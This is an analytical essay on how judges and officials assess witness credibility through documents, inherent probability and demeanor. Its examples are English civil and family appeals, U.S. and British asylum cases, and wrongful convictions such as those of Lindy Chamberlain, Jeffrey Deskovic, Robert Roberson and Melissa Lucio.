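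| Email from Wynne's solicitor after a meeting with Mrs Marshall, August 2019 | She had suggested making personal gifts to Wynne and to her son | The parties were discussing something extra but had not agreed it |
| Spreadsheet for the lenders, January 2020 | Each partner's split was a third | The figures came from Wynne's side |
| Email from the Marshalls' solicitor, February 2020 | A third of the profits would go to Wynne's company | A new proposal, in return for Wynne putting up his barn as security, which fell through |
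| Email from the Marshalls' solicitor, June 2020 | Mrs Marshall's son wanted "something to evidence the split" | A split that simple would not have needed a draft |

Wynne's case was also inconsistent. He often changed his answers in court and had trouble remembering the questions. His formal claim gave the Marshalls two-thirds of the profits, but his emails of June 2019 divided the money equally between him, the couple and Mrs Marshall's son, Ian Lucas. Lucas testified that Wynne had not been introduced to the Marshalls until March 2019, a month after the supposed agreement.

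The claim was also improbable. The Marshalls were counting on the development to pay for their retirement, and Matthews doubted they would have promised away a third of the profits within days of losing their buyer. Lady Justice Falk, who heard the appeal in 2026, added that Wynne would have borne none of the losses. His company was also largely absent from the site from about July 2020, which seems more likely of a builder who was unpaid or busy than of a partner waiting for his share.

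Matthews concluded that Wynne had persuaded himself that the Marshalls had agreed. Lord Pearce had described this kind of witness in a 1968 case, saying that people who feel morally in the right can easily and unconsciously "conjure up a legal right that did not exist". Wynne had to prove the agreement and had not done so. The appeal judges upheld the decision.

The reasoning is weakest on the email of June 2020. The Marshalls' own solicitor sent it months after the proposal about the barn had collapsed, and could not explain it. People often ask lawyers to write down simple agreements. Falk's better answer was that the parties had never settled which costs to deduct before dividing the profits, so the emails were consistent with talks that led nowhere.

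Matthews relied on witnesses' recollections as well as documents. He accepted Lucas's recollection of when the parties met, and Lucas's and Mrs Marshall's account of how they signed the contract. In his judgment, before discussing the documents, he described Lucas as "careful" and Mrs Marshall as "very businesslike", which are partly impressions of manner, though he may not have reasoned in that order. Mrs Marshall could not remember the August 2019 meeting at all, and Matthews did not discuss whether that made her other recollections less reliable.

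### Objections from other judges

Wynne's lawyer argued on appeal that judges should give contemporaneous documents primacy. Falk could not "straightforwardly accept" this. She agreed that documents often deserve significant weight, because memory is fallible and the documents predate any dispute. But she said a judge must also consider the witnesses' evidence, their motives and the inherent probabilities. Documents may be critical in deciding whether someone is lying, but even then they are "only part of an overall picture". Warby, who had insisted on starting with the documents in Dutta's case, sat with her and agreed.

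South Square's *New Judgment*, a note from the chambers of the barristers who won the appeal, takes Falk to mean that *Gestmin* is not an inflexible rule. Leggatt had not quite said that it was, as he was writing about commercial cases and included probable facts alongside documents. He and Matthews differ mainly over recollection, which Leggatt would have judges almost disregard in *Gestmin* cases and which Matthews used on two important points.

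An earlier case shows what can go wrong when a judge disregards recollection entirely. Nicholas Martin, a screenwriter, and Julia Kogan, an opera singer, were a couple while he was writing early drafts of the film *Florence Foster Jenkins*. After they separated, they disagreed about whether she was a joint author. The trial judge thought both were honest. He read *Gestmin* as a warning to place little or no reliance on memory, so he decided the case from the documents and agreed facts alone. In one email Kogan had told Martin "this is totally your baby", and her diary recorded the day he finished the first draft. The judge found that Martin was the sole author.

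In *Martin v Kogan* (2019), the Court of Appeal said the trial judge had made a "serious error" by reading *Gestmin* as a general rule. It was one of several judicial reminders that memory is fallible and that judges should weigh testimony alongside documents. Kogan had written a scene-by-scene account of her contributions, which her lawyer said had gone largely unchallenged. Quarterly Medical Law Review's *CXB v North West Anglia NHS Foundation Trust* (2019) notes that judges must still make findings on all the evidence, even though memory is fallible.

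At the 2021 retrial, Kogan asked for half the copyright. The new judge called parts of her evidence "very unreliable", according to Slaughter and May's *Is your joint copyright work purple or red blue*, but found that she had made significant early contributions, including the first idea for the film. Wolters Kluwer's *Martin v Kogan 2* gives her final share as 20%.

Kogan's share therefore rose from nothing to a fifth when a judge considered her testimony as well as the documents. Her testimony may not explain the whole change, because the Court of Appeal had also corrected the first judge's view of the law on joint authorship. But the documents were likely to understate her part. Emails and drafts show who typed the script, while a couple talking about a film at home leave few records of who thought of what.

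### Family cases with few documents

Family judges have resisted the change most. A legal direction for them, reproduced by Child Protection Resource, states that a court is likely to place considerable weight on its impression of the parents. Lord Justice Jackson (2021) gave the leading modern defense of this practice in *B-M (Children)*, a family case in which the Court of Appeal allowed judges to consider the impression a witness makes. Two sisters had accused their mother's partner of sexually abusing them over several years. The trial judge believed them and wrote that the elder had given "powerful and compelling" evidence, "delivered calmly and quietly".

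The mother and her partner appealed, relying on *Gestmin* and *SS (Sri Lanka)*. Jackson replied that remarks about business conversations or an asylum claim do not transfer easily to a family court. He said that no judge should normally decide credibility from manner alone, but that few documents are likely to record what happens inside a home. Family judges also have to predict how people will behave, and he thought demeanor may show what sort of person a witness really is. He hoped judges would in future give "short shrift" to lawyers who labored the point.

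Jackson also quoted Lady Justice Macur's 2013 warning to family judges against assessing witnesses "solely" by their behavior in the witness box. Seven years earlier, in the case of the veiled witness, she had called observing demeanor essential.

A shortage of documents makes demeanor more tempting to rely on but no more informative, and the likelihood ratio for an ordinary observer's accusation remains 1.2. Jackson also believed that long experience of children's accounts teaches judges to tell sound allegations from unsound ones, but professionals in experiments have done no better than other people. He could reply that Bond and DePaulo's average does not cover speakers under 17.

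The trial judge in *B-M* also had reasons for her decision other than demeanor. The sisters' core accounts had stayed consistent and survived long cross-examination, and the man had been living in or visiting the home at the times they described. Jackson could therefore have upheld her findings without defending the use of demeanor.

### Self-serving and missing documents

A document's reliability depends on the reasons its writer had for being accurate. Hill points out that people who realize they are in the wrong may start preparing an excuse at once, and a note they write that evening will later count as contemporaneous. He suggests asking whether the writer knew the record would matter and whether it served the writer's interests. He prefers the records of institutions with no stake in the dispute, such as banks and the Land Registry.

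In a 2019 case that Hill quotes, Lord Justice Males put particular trust in internal emails and instant messages because people let their guard down in them. But even a sincere document may prove little. Wynne's messages were good evidence that he expected a share of the profits, but they could not show that the Marshalls had promised him one.

In 2011 Lady Justice Arden held that a judge may count a missing record against a witness's account if the record would probably exist were the account true, and the side responsible for producing it has not done so. Falk reasoned similarly when she asked why Wynne had insisted on a written building contract but not on putting the profit share in writing at the same time. The inference depends on what people in that situation normally write down, so it is reasonable for a building contract but much less so for Kogan's conversations with Martin.

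### Assumptions about what is probable

Inherent probability is a starting estimate, like the employer's suspicion of the night porter before anyone had watched his interview. English judges do not calculate it, but some invented figures show how much a judge's conclusion depends on it.

Suppose a judge thinks there was a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the Marshalls would agree to share their profits. The judge then reads Wynne's message to the broker. A builder with an agreement might well write it, but so might one who only hoped for an agreement. If the builder with an agreement is twice as likely to write it, the odds become 2 to 9, or about 18%, and Wynne loses. A second judge, who knows more builders and thinks such deals are common, starts at 40%. The same message raises that judge's estimate to 57%, which is enough for Wynne to win a civil case.

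If Mrs Marshall had written to confirm the share, and such a letter was 50 times as likely if she had agreed, the first judge would put the probability that she agreed at 85% and the second at 97%. Strong documents bring judges to the same result despite their different assumptions, which decide the case only when the documents are weak.

Judgments of inherent probability can rest on assumptions that are hard to check. In *B-M*, the trial judge thought it "highly improbable" that the sisters, their father or their grandmother would invent sexual allegations, because of the family's ideas of shame and honor. She also thought that shame had probably delayed the elder sister's complaint. Both may be true, but then shame discourages true complaints as well as false ones. If it prevented nine in ten of each, the remaining complaints would be no more likely to be true. The judge's argument works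 only if shame discourages liars more than victims. That is plausible, since a victim may badly need to escape, but the family's agreement that abuse would bring shame did not establish it.

Judges can also rely on assumptions when they assess consistency. The same judge said that victims of abuse can be expected to give somewhat inconsistent accounts, and that the elder sister's new allegations during the hearing made her more credible. The mother's lawyer called this circular, because it explained the flaws in the account by assuming the account was true. Jackson saw no error. He thought the judge was applying an ordinary understanding of how people behave, and that most of the supposed inconsistencies were merely differences between the sisters about how often the abuse occurred and how long it lasted.

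### How accurate the method is

Leggatt's lecture makes a strong case against relying on demeanor but does not measure how well judges do when they rely on documents and inherent probability instead. He had planned to cover research on inconsistency and cross-examination but ran out of time. The court cases can't settle the question either, because nobody has an independent record of what the Marshalls said to Wynne.

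Experiments have tested some parts of the method. In the briefcase experiment, which corresponds to the second step, liars often contradicted fingerprint evidence they did not know about. Structured techniques of this kind have done better than unaided judgment. But the interviewers in these studies had training and could plan their questions around evidence the speaker had not seen. In civil litigation, both sides usually exchange their documents long before trial, so a dishonest witness has time to prepare a story that fits them.

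The evidence for judging plausibility is much weaker. In Hartwig and Bond's analysis, observers were much more likely to disbelieve a speaker whose story was implausible, but implausibility was only weakly related to lying. Those observers had no files and knew nothing about the speakers, so a judge who has spent days on a case may do better. Even so, most of the method's advantage probably comes from comparing testimony with facts that someone else recorded. A judge who has no such facts and simply finds a story hard to believe may not detect lies much better than one who watches the witness's face.

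## Asylum claims, where documents are few

People who flee persecution often arrive with no evidence except their own account, because governments rarely give torture victims a record of what was done to them. In its report on the REAL ID Act, the U.S. Congress (2005) accepted that many people with valid asylum claims have little or no evidence to support them. U.S. law therefore lets applicants win on their testimony alone if it is credible, persuasive and specific enough. Katherine Melloy's article *Telling Truths* points out that being believed is essential for most applicants.

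The Court of Appeal's *SB (Sri Lanka) v The Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2019) shows how little evidence a tribunal may have. A Sri Lankan man said he had sold gold for an army officer, Major Alwis, who had dealings with the Tamil Tigers, the rebels in the country's civil war. He had also escorted two Tamils to Singapore, and said the police wanted him for it after they arrested the major in 2014. The tribunal had nothing from the Sri Lankan authorities about whether they were looking for him, no confirmation of the major's arrest, and no copy of the list of people whom officials would stop at the airport.

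Asylum judges also often hear applicants through an interpreter. *Miss Demeanour and her concertina* quotes Lord Justice Scrutton, who said in 1922 that he had "never yet seen a witness giving evidence through an interpreter" whose honesty he could judge. The lawyer in *SS (Sri Lanka)* argued that immigration judges learn to read the demeanor of people of different nationalities, but Leggatt knew of no evidence that members of any ethnic group share signs of lying.

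### What the REAL ID Act allows

The REAL ID Act, which became law in May 2005, lets American immigration judges rely on demeanor. Its credibility clause, now in the *Aliens and Nationality* title of the U.S. Code, requires them to consider all the circumstances and lists the grounds they may use for a finding. The list begins with demeanor, candor and responsiveness. It also includes how plausible the account is, whether the applicant's written and spoken statements agree, and whether those statements fit other evidence, such as State Department reports on the country. A judge may rely on an inconsistency even if it does not go "to the heart of the applicant's claim". Judges do not start by presuming that applicants are telling the truth.

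Congress expected judges to use the aspects of demeanor that indicate truth or deception. It did not explain how to identify them, but it quoted an earlier court decision that mentioned a witness's facial expression, posture, nervousness, changes of color under questioning and pace of speech. Many people associate several of these, such as posture and nervousness, with lying, but they have little relation to it.

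Under the report's safeguards, a finding must be reasonable and take account of the applicant's circumstances. Congress also expected judges to describe their grounds, even when they relied entirely on demeanor. This description lets an appeal court see what the judge noticed, but it does not make nervousness better evidence of lying.

One supporter of the bill, in a speech in the Congressional Record (2005), argued that if juries can send defendants to prison for life because they disbelieve them, an immigration judge can refuse asylum for the same reason. But jurors who disbelieve a defendant can convict only if the prosecution has proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt. An asylum applicant has to prove the claim, and usually loses if the judge rejects the only testimony supporting it.

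### How American appeal courts review these findings

An applicant who loses before an immigration judge can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Justice Department, and then ask a federal appeals court to review the decision. The court must accept the findings of fact unless "any reasonable adjudicator would be compelled to conclude to the contrary". This test is harder to meet than the one in *Anderson*, which lets appeal judges reverse a finding they firmly believe is a mistake. In an asylum case, they must uphold even such a finding if a reasonable judge could have made it.

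In *Garland v. Ming Dai* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court settled how strictly to apply this rule. Ming Dai, who came from China on a tourist visa, testified that officials had forced his wife to have an abortion in 2009. He said that when he tried to stop them, the police broke his ribs, dislocated his shoulder and jailed him for ten days. In his application, he asked for asylum so that he could bring his wife and daughter to safety in the United States. He did not mention that they had already traveled there with him and returned to China.

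The immigration judge noted that Dai "paused at length" when confronted with this. Asked for the "real story", Dai said his daughter had gone back for school and his wife for her job and her elderly father. He said he had stayed because he was in a bad mood, could not find work and had a friend in the country. The judge refused asylum but never stated explicitly that Dai was not credible.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, treated an applicant's testimony as true unless there was an explicit finding against the applicant's credibility. It therefore found Dai eligible for asylum. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this rule. Justice Gorsuch explained that when a judge makes no explicit finding, the Act presumes the applicant credible only in the appeal to the Board, and that the Board can reject this presumption without using any particular words.

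Gorsuch also distinguished credibility from persuasiveness, so an applicant the judge considers honest can still lose if other evidence outweighs the testimony. Dai lost later that year in the Ninth Circuit's *Dai v. Garland* (2021).

Although Gorsuch remarked that the immigration judge, "who actually observes the witness", is best placed to assess credibility, Dai's pause added very little to the case against him, because a reader of the transcript would have learned that he had left out his family's trip, and why he had stayed. Even that evidence had limits, since his wife could have suffered a forced abortion in 2009 and later gone home to look after her father. Her return does suggest, though, that she was not afraid of further persecution.

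### A claim that failed because of fidgeting

Demeanor mattered far more in the Ninth Circuit's *Singh v. Bondi* (2025). Daya Singh, from India, said he had been attacked twice. He answered his own lawyer's questions readily, directly and without emotion. When the immigration judge asked follow-up questions, he began to fidget, bobbed his leg and seemed increasingly frustrated. When challenged about discrepancies in his testimony, he grew nervous and reluctant to answer. The judge associated this more with dishonesty than with genuine anxiety.

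The appeals court upheld the finding in August 2025. It held that any one of the grounds in the REAL ID Act can be enough to support such a finding, and that the judge's detailed, firsthand observations of Singh's demeanor were substantial evidence. The decision mentions the discrepancies without describing them.

The judge could compare Singh's behavior with his earlier calm, but the questioner had also changed. An honest man may well become agitated when the official who can deport him starts to doubt his story. Fidgeting is also one of the weakest signs of lying.

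Singh had some documents, but the immigration judge gave them limited weight. They included signed statements from his parents, members of his political party and people who said they had seen the attacks, but none of these people was available for cross-examination. At least one medical record dated from ten months after the second alleged attack. A party leader Singh had never met signed a letter for him. A court has good reason to be wary of such documents, but a persecuted man's family and political allies are often the only people who can vouch for him.

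In *Xu v. Bondi* (2026), the Ninth Circuit reviewed a credibility finding based partly on demeanor. Zhanhui Xu, from China, had applied for asylum more than three years after arriving, past the one-year deadline, and relied on his recent conversion to Christianity to excuse the delay. The immigration judge cited his demeanor, his responsiveness, and changes and omissions in his testimony. The appeals court said its own review of the record confirmed all of these. A transcript can show that a story changed, but the court probably had only the immigration judge's description of Xu's demeanor. Other courts also largely accept immigration judges' findings about demeanor, and the Fourth Circuit (2009) called for "great deference" to them.

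### Rules in other countries

In *SB*, Lord Justice Green listed five ways in which British courts test an asylum seeker's account:

1. whether the person told investigators the same thing at different times;
2. whether the person's past conduct fits the story;
3. whether the established facts put the person in a group known to be at risk;
4. whether evidence is missing that the person should have been able to produce;
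5. whether the account as a whole is plausible.

Green said the list was not exhaustive, so it does not forbid the use of demeanor. But he left demeanor out of it, while the American statute lists demeanor first.

*Beyond Proof*, a 2013 report by UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, treats demeanor as an unreliable guide and directs officials in the European Union to the detail, consistency and plausibility of an account. The EU Agency for Asylum's practical guide to assessing evidence uses much the same indicators. Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board lets its members consider demeanor but urges caution. Canadian law also presumes that a claimant's sworn testimony is true unless there is reason to doubt it. The U.S. REAL ID Act gives applicants no such presumption at their first hearing.

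### Contradictions that came from the officials

Consistency and plausibility are better tests than demeanor only if officials apply them carefully. The tribunal judge in *SB* called the man's account "riddled with inconsistencies". The Court of Appeal found that the two most important were the officials' mistakes.

The first concerned his job. At a short screening interview, an official read out a list that included the armed forces, the government, the judiciary and the media, and asked whether he had ever worked for any of them. The form records a single "No" for the whole list. He gave his occupation as shop manager. At a full interview five months later, he said he had been personal assistant to a Sri Lankan minister until 2009. The tribunal judge considered this the most obvious inconsistency in the case.

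Green could see no contradiction in the man having worked as a shop manager in Britain and, at a different time, as a minister's assistant in Sri Lanka. The man had explained that the assistant's post was a political appointment rather than a government job. The tribunal judge had not mentioned a letter from the Sri Lankan parliament to the British High Commission that named the man as the minister's assistant, and nobody had challenged the letter as a forgery.

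The second was a wrong date. The Home Office wrote in its refusal letter that he had left Sri Lanka on his own passport in 2014. If so, the authorities probably had little interest in him, since they could have stopped him at the airport. But he had last left in January 2010, more than four years before the major's alleged arrest. Someone had miscopied the date, and the tribunal judge repeated it without checking the interview notes.

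The tribunal judge also found it suspicious that the man did not know Major Alwis's first name, although the major had been to his wedding. The man had explained that Sinhalese people, Sri Lanka's majority, have long strings of names and usually go by only one. He had seven himself. An official who judges the plausibility of such a story by English habits may mistake an ordinary custom for a lie. Green concluded that a different judge should rehear the case.

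A similar slip arose in *Eqbal v. Blanche*, a US Fifth Circuit case from August 2026. Salaruddin Eqbal said that he had been a bodyguard for Mohammad Qasim Fahim, an opponent of the Taliban who later became Afghanistan's vice president. Notes of his first interview gave his starting date as 1972, but he later said 1993. He had told the interviewer 1372, the Afghan calendar year that corresponds to 1993, and the interpreter had written 1972. Eqbal, who had no lawyer, explained this repeatedly. The immigration judge still counted the date against him, although Eqbal was born in 1974 and the Taliban did not exist in 1972.

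The immigration judge also asked Eqbal whether he remembered telling the first interviewer that he had never been detained. The notes from that interview described his month in a Taliban prison, but Eqbal tried to explain the supposed omission. An honest person may accept a judge's false premise and then seem evasive while trying to account for it.

The appeals court sent the case back and told the immigration authorities to reconsider Eqbal's credibility and to look properly at photographs of him with Afghan leaders, his government identity cards and Taliban warrants for his arrest. The court still allowed them to take into account that he had not claimed until his hearing that the Taliban injured his hand at the airport.

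Appeals courts reviewed *Eqbal* and *Singh* under the same deferential test. Eqbal won because the mistakes about him were in the written record, where three judges who had never met him could find them. If the immigration judge had misread Singh's bobbing leg, nobody could have shown it from the record.

### Trauma, memory and emotion

Applicants sometimes contradict themselves without lying. Herlihy, Scragg and Turner (2002, *British Medical Journal*) interviewed 39 refugees from Kosovo and Bosnia twice. Each described one traumatic event and one ordinary one. All already had permission to stay in Britain, so they had little reason to lie.

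The refugees' accounts often changed between interviews, more in details they considered peripheral than in central ones. Among those with severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress, discrepancies were more common when the gap between interviews was longer. The study had no group of liars, so it cannot show how much an inconsistency should count against someone. But it suggests that contradictions in central details deserve more weight than those in peripheral ones. The REAL ID Act allows judges to ignore this distinction.

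Long gaps are common in asylum cases. In *SB*, the man's two interviews were five months apart, and the tribunal decided his appeal a year after the second. He had depression at the time of the screening interview and said it had affected his memory.

In a law journal article on flaws in the asylum process, Eyster (2012) proposes revising the credibility rules to match the science of memory and admitting expert testimony on it. An expert could explain why honest applicants' accounts change, but could not determine whether a particular change was honest.

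Trauma can also affect demeanor, so that some survivors become agitated when they describe what happened to them and others seem detached. The Scottish mock jurors who discussed a rape trial could not agree on how upset a truthful woman would be. Asylum officials can infer even less from demeanor when the applicant comes from a country with different customs about showing grief or fear to strangers. Singh's calm answers might have struck another judge as rehearsed.

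### Why results differ between judges

Officials who hear similar asylum claims can reach very different results, which suggests that credibility is not easy to judge. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that in the Miami immigration court, Colombians had an 88% chance of winning asylum before one judge and a 5% chance before another.

If the two judges had heard the same 100 claims, they would have disagreed about at least 83. One of them would have been wrong each time, so together they would have made at least 83 mistakes in 200 decisions. In reality they heard different people, and differences between the claims may explain some of the gap, though it is hard to believe that they explain most of it.

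The figures do not show which judge was more accurate, or that demeanor caused the difference. One judge may have demanded more documents or required more danger to justify asylum. The two may also have been equally good at spotting lies but differed in how suspicious they were, like the invented observers Ana and Ben. Equal grant rates would not prove that judges agree, either, since two judges who each grant 40 claims in 100 may grant different ones.

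Researchers could test what demeanor contributes by giving several judges the same cases, some on video and some as transcripts, and comparing how often the judges agree in each format. But agreement would not prove accuracy, because judges who all believe that liars fidget would agree about an applicant who fidgets, whether or not he was lying.

### Whether officials have anything better

The best argument for continuing to use demeanor is that officials have to decide somehow, even though they cannot check most of what they hear and honest applicants contradict themselves. Arthur (2021), in *Supreme Court Reverses Ninth Circuit's Illogical Credibility Rule*, stresses that only the immigration judge sees and hears the applicant. Arthur is a former immigration judge who drafted the credibility clause as a congressional staffer, and he writes for a group that favors lower immigration. Congress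 quoted a 1985 decision that credited immigration judges with an acquired skill for hearing "the ring of truth". However, the studies of police officers and other professionals give little reason to think experience alone produces such a skill.

Arthur also reports that immigration judges often avoid an explicit finding because they do not want to tell applicants that they are lying. This may protect some applicants, but it also leaves them without a clear explanation of why they lost.

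Demeanor is still weak evidence when a tribunal has little else to go on. The law already deals with uncertainty by setting how much an applicant must prove. Green pointed out in *SB* that the question is whether a person would be at risk, not whether every event in the story happened. Suppose a tribunal thinks there is a 30% chance that a man's account is true, and that the police would certainly torture him if it were. The risk to him is then at least 30%. If an observer of average ability watches him and decides that he is lying, the chance that his account is true falls to about 26%. Tribunals do not calculate in this way, and countries differ in how firmly an applicant must prove past events. But a tribunal that considered a 30% chance of torture a serious risk could hardly consider a 26% chance safe.

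Even a proven lie may not settle an asylum claim. Green accepted that genuine refugees sometimes exaggerate or invent evidence because they fear that officials will wrongly reject them. A man may lie about being paid to smuggle people and still face torture if he goes home.

Consistency and plausibility can mislead officials too, as *SB* and *Eqbal* show, but officials can check judgments based on them. Before treating a contradiction as a lie, an official can compare it with the original interview notes, ask the interpreter about it and give the applicant a chance to explain. In Eqbal's case, converting one date from the Afghan calendar would have removed the main reason for disbelieving him.

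## Wrongful convictions in which grief or behavior was read as guilt

Asylum officials seldom find out whether someone they disbelieved was telling the truth, but DNA or new medical evidence occasionally shows that a convicted defendant was innocent. Lawyers can then trace how people interpreted the defendant's behavior. Most of this behavior took place outside court, at a hospital, a wake or a police station. Witnesses and detectives compared it with how they thought a bereaved person should act.

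### Two quashed convictions

Lindy Chamberlain's daughter Azaria disappeared from a tent near Uluru, in central Australia, in August 1980. Chamberlain said a dingo had taken the baby. She described the loss calmly in television interviews, and many Australians thought her too composed for a grieving mother.

A jury convicted Chamberlain of murder in 1982, after an expert testified that stains in the family's car were a baby's blood. In 1986 searchers found Azaria's jacket in an area with dingo lairs, and the authorities released Chamberlain. A royal commission found the blood evidence unreliable, an appeal court quashed the conviction in 1988, and a coroner concluded in 2012 that a dingo had taken the baby. Because the jurors had heard seemingly strong scientific evidence, nobody can say how much her manner influenced them. But her manner may help explain why so many people were ready to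 believe in a murder with no body and no plausible motive.

Jeffrey Deskovic was 16 in 1989, when someone raped and murdered a girl from his school in Peekskill, New York. Detectives found it suspicious that he wept openly and went to her wake more than once, though he barely knew her. He confessed after six hours of questioning, and the jury convicted him on the basis of that confession, according to the Innocence Project's *Jeffrey Deskovic celebrates his first year of freedom on Friday*. Tests before the trial had shown that the semen from the crime scene was not his. In September 2006 a DNA database matched it to a convicted murderer, and Deskovic went free.

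The local district attorney asked two retired judges and two other lawyers to find out what had gone wrong. In *Report on the Conviction of Jeffrey Deskovic*, Snyder, McQuillan and colleagues (2007) blamed tunnel vision. Reid, a company that trains interrogators, quotes their main findings in *Jeffrey Deskovic was wrongfully convicted of murder* (2007). The police settled on Deskovic too early, partly because an inaccurate profile of the killer pointed toward him, and then exploited his youth and vulnerability to get a confession. Prosecutors did not reconsider when the scientific evidence contradicted their case. His grief was therefore only one of several reasons the police suspected him early on.

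### Robert Roberson

In January 2002 Robert Roberson took his unconscious two-year-old daughter, Nikki, to an emergency room in Palestine, Texas, and said she had fallen out of bed. The Marshall Project's *Robert Roberson's Death Penalty Case Shows How Justice System Fails People* (2024) reports that a nurse thought it strange that he had dressed Nikki before leaving home. Later, while showing detectives around his kitchen, he stopped to make a sandwich. "He's not getting mad, he's not getting sad, he's just not right," recalled Brian Wharton, the lead detective. Prosecutors used such details at the 2003 trial to portray Roberson as callous, and the jury sentenced him to death.

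The main evidence was a doctor's diagnosis of shaken baby syndrome, which doctors at the time could presume from bleeding on the brain, bleeding behind the retinas and brain swelling. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that Roberson's trial lawyer accepted the diagnosis and argued only that Roberson had not meant to kill Nikki. The jury also heard disputed testimony that he had been violent, and a nurse's claim that Nikki had been sexually abused, which another of the prosecution's medical witnesses rejected. One juror, Terre Compton, said in 2024 that the jury based its verdict entirely on shaken baby syndrome.

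If Compton is right, Roberson's manner had little direct effect on the jury, though it may have mattered more at the hospital. In *An Autistic Man Faces Execution*, written for the Innocence Project, which supports Roberson, Sanford (2024) argues that staff took Roberson's lack of emotion as a sign of abuse and called the police, and that everyone then stopped looking for other causes. Wharton, who now believes Roberson is innocent, instead emphasizes the doctors' diagnosis, which he says he accepted before making the arrest.

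Roberson was diagnosed with autism in 2018. The psychologist Diane Mosnik testified that year that autism helped explain his flat expression, the sandwich and his reliance on routines such as dressing his daughter before going out. The district attorney suggested antisocial personality disorder instead. Mosnik replied that people with that disorder usually have strong social skills, while Roberson's ability to solve social problems was like an 11-year-old's.

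Autism gives an innocent explanation for Roberson's manner but doesn't rule out that he hurt his child, so the case for his innocence depends on the medical evidence. Researchers have found that short falls and some illnesses can produce the same three symptoms as shaking. Experts for Roberson concluded that Nikki probably died of undiagnosed pneumonia, made worse by drugs that doctors no longer prescribe to children.

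Roberson's conviction still stands. In October 2025, a week before his scheduled execution, the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals' *Ex parte Robert Leslie Roberson, III* (2025) halted it and asked the trial court to decide only whether the change in science that won Andrew Roark a new trial should do the same for Roberson. According to The Texas Tribune (2025), the court dismissed his claim of actual innocence on procedural grounds, without deciding whether it was true. Davis Vanguard's *Texas Court Steps In to Prevent Possible Wrongful Execution of Robert Roberson* (2025) quotes one judge's objection that doubts about shaken baby syndrome would hurt him. His defense at trial was that shaking alone could kill a child by accident, so without the syndrome jurors would be even less likely to think the death unintentional. That objection is a fair answer to the old defense, but it doesn't address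 the new claim that nobody hurt Nikki.

Roberson was still on death row on December 4, 2026. That day, his lawyers told the trial court about a similar Texas case in which the charges were dismissed in September, according to KTBB's *Roberson's lawyers push for new hearing*. They want the court to set dates for a hearing on the evidence.

### Melissa Lucio

Demeanor was a much more explicit part of the case of another Texas parent, Melissa Lucio. In February 2007 paramedics found her two-year-old daughter, Mariah, lying on the floor without a pulse. Lucio said the girl had fallen down some stairs. One paramedic found Lucio's "distant" behavior so unusual that he put it in his report. In *Lucio v. State*, the 2011 decision that upheld her conviction, Judge Hervey quotes the paramedic and Victor Escalón, a Texas Ranger who joined the interrogation that night after about two and a half hours.

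Escalón told the jury that when he walked in, Lucio had her head down and was not making eye contact. "So right there and then, I knew she did something," he testified. He took her slouch to mean that she had given up and wanted to confess, and said that suspects' demeanor was "pretty much similar" every time. He called the difference between guilty and innocent people "black and white" and said that an innocent person gets upset, tells the officer to go away and asks for a lawyer.

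Lucio had reasons to slump other than guilt. Her child had died a few hours earlier, and several officers had been questioning her since ten at night. Escalón also held her lack of anger against her, but Bingham noticed that judges may hold anger against a witness accused of lying, so an honest person may be disbelieved either way. Escalón was confident that the signs are always the same, but if he presses slouching suspects until they admit something, even false admissions will seem to confirm his theory.

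After about 20 minutes with Escalón, Lucio began to admit hurting Mariah. She said she had hit, pinched and bitten her, and showed on a doll how she had spanked her. She never admitted hitting the girl's head, and Mariah died of a head injury. The jury also heard that Lucio had told her sister by phone, "This was me. I did it." A doctor called it the worst case of child abuse he had seen in 30 years, and a pathologist testified that a fall could not have caused the injuries. Lucio's lawyer conceded that she had abused Mariah but denied that she had killed her.

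The trial judge, Arturo Nelson, had refused to let the defense call an expert to explain that Lucio's posture and admissions showed submission to aggressive men in authority. He later changed his mind about the case, for reasons given in the 138th Judicial District Court of Cameron County's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2025). Relying on the neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett, he found that Escalón's testimony was false, because no pattern of physical signals expresses guilt or innocence in everyone. He also found a reasonable likelihood that the testimony had affected the jury.

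Most of Nelson's findings concerned other evidence. A clotting disorder brought on by a fall could have caused the bruises. The pathologist had been wrong to say that the head injury must have happened within 24 hours of death, and researchers had discredited the bite-mark evidence. Prosecutors agreed that the state had withheld statements in which Lucio's other children supported her account of a fall. Nelson concluded that Lucio was innocent.

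In Texas, a trial judge's findings in such a review are only a recommendation. On September 24, 2026, the Court of Criminal Appeals declined to adopt any of them and left Lucio's death sentence in place. The court objected that the findings "exclusively reflect Applicant's interpretation of the evidence" (Runnels (2026), *Lower court's findings on Melissa Lucio's innocence struck down*). Four of the nine judges dissented. One judge in the majority wrote that a clotting disorder could not by itself explain the bruising (Brown (2026), *Melissa Lucio stays on Texas death row*). Lucio's lawyers plan to go to federal court (ABC News (2026), *Texas appeals court rejects ruling of innocence for woman on death row*).

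Courts have cleared Chamberlain and Deskovic, so their cases show that innocent people's grief can arouse suspicion. Roberson and Lucio may be innocent, but their convictions stand, so their cases are not established errors. Escalón's reasoning from how Lucio sat would be bad even if she were guilty, since an exhausted innocent woman could have sat the same way.

### How suspicion affects other evidence

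An ordinary observer's impression that a parent is lying is weak evidence and should barely raise suspicion of abuse. A parent's strange manner does more damage when investigators let it determine what they do next.

The psychologist Saul Kassin, in a commentary published by Newswise before Lucio's scheduled execution in 2022, calls her case an example of "cumulative disadvantage". Police decided at once, on a hunch, that she was guilty and that her more than 100 denials were lies. Every later step began from that assumption. The legal scholars Richard Leo and Steven Drizin identify three errors that lead to a false confession. Investigators first mistake an innocent person for a guilty one, then use coercion, and then let slip details of the crime that make the confession sound authentic. Demeanor matters most in the first error, and by trial, jurors may see only the confession.

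Suspicion can also change how experts read physical evidence. According to Roberson's supporters, the medical examiner in his case classified Nikki's death as a homicide after the police had told the examiner of his arrest for capital murder. Suppose a detective thinks there is a 12% chance that a father killed his child, and a pathologist working independently reports a homicide. If that finding is nine times as likely when the father killed the child as when he did not, the detective should raise the probability to about 55%. But if the pathologist would have called any such death a homicide after hearing of an arrest, the report adds no evidence and the probability stays at 12%. A jury that hears about both the father's manner and the pathologist's report may count the same suspicion twice.

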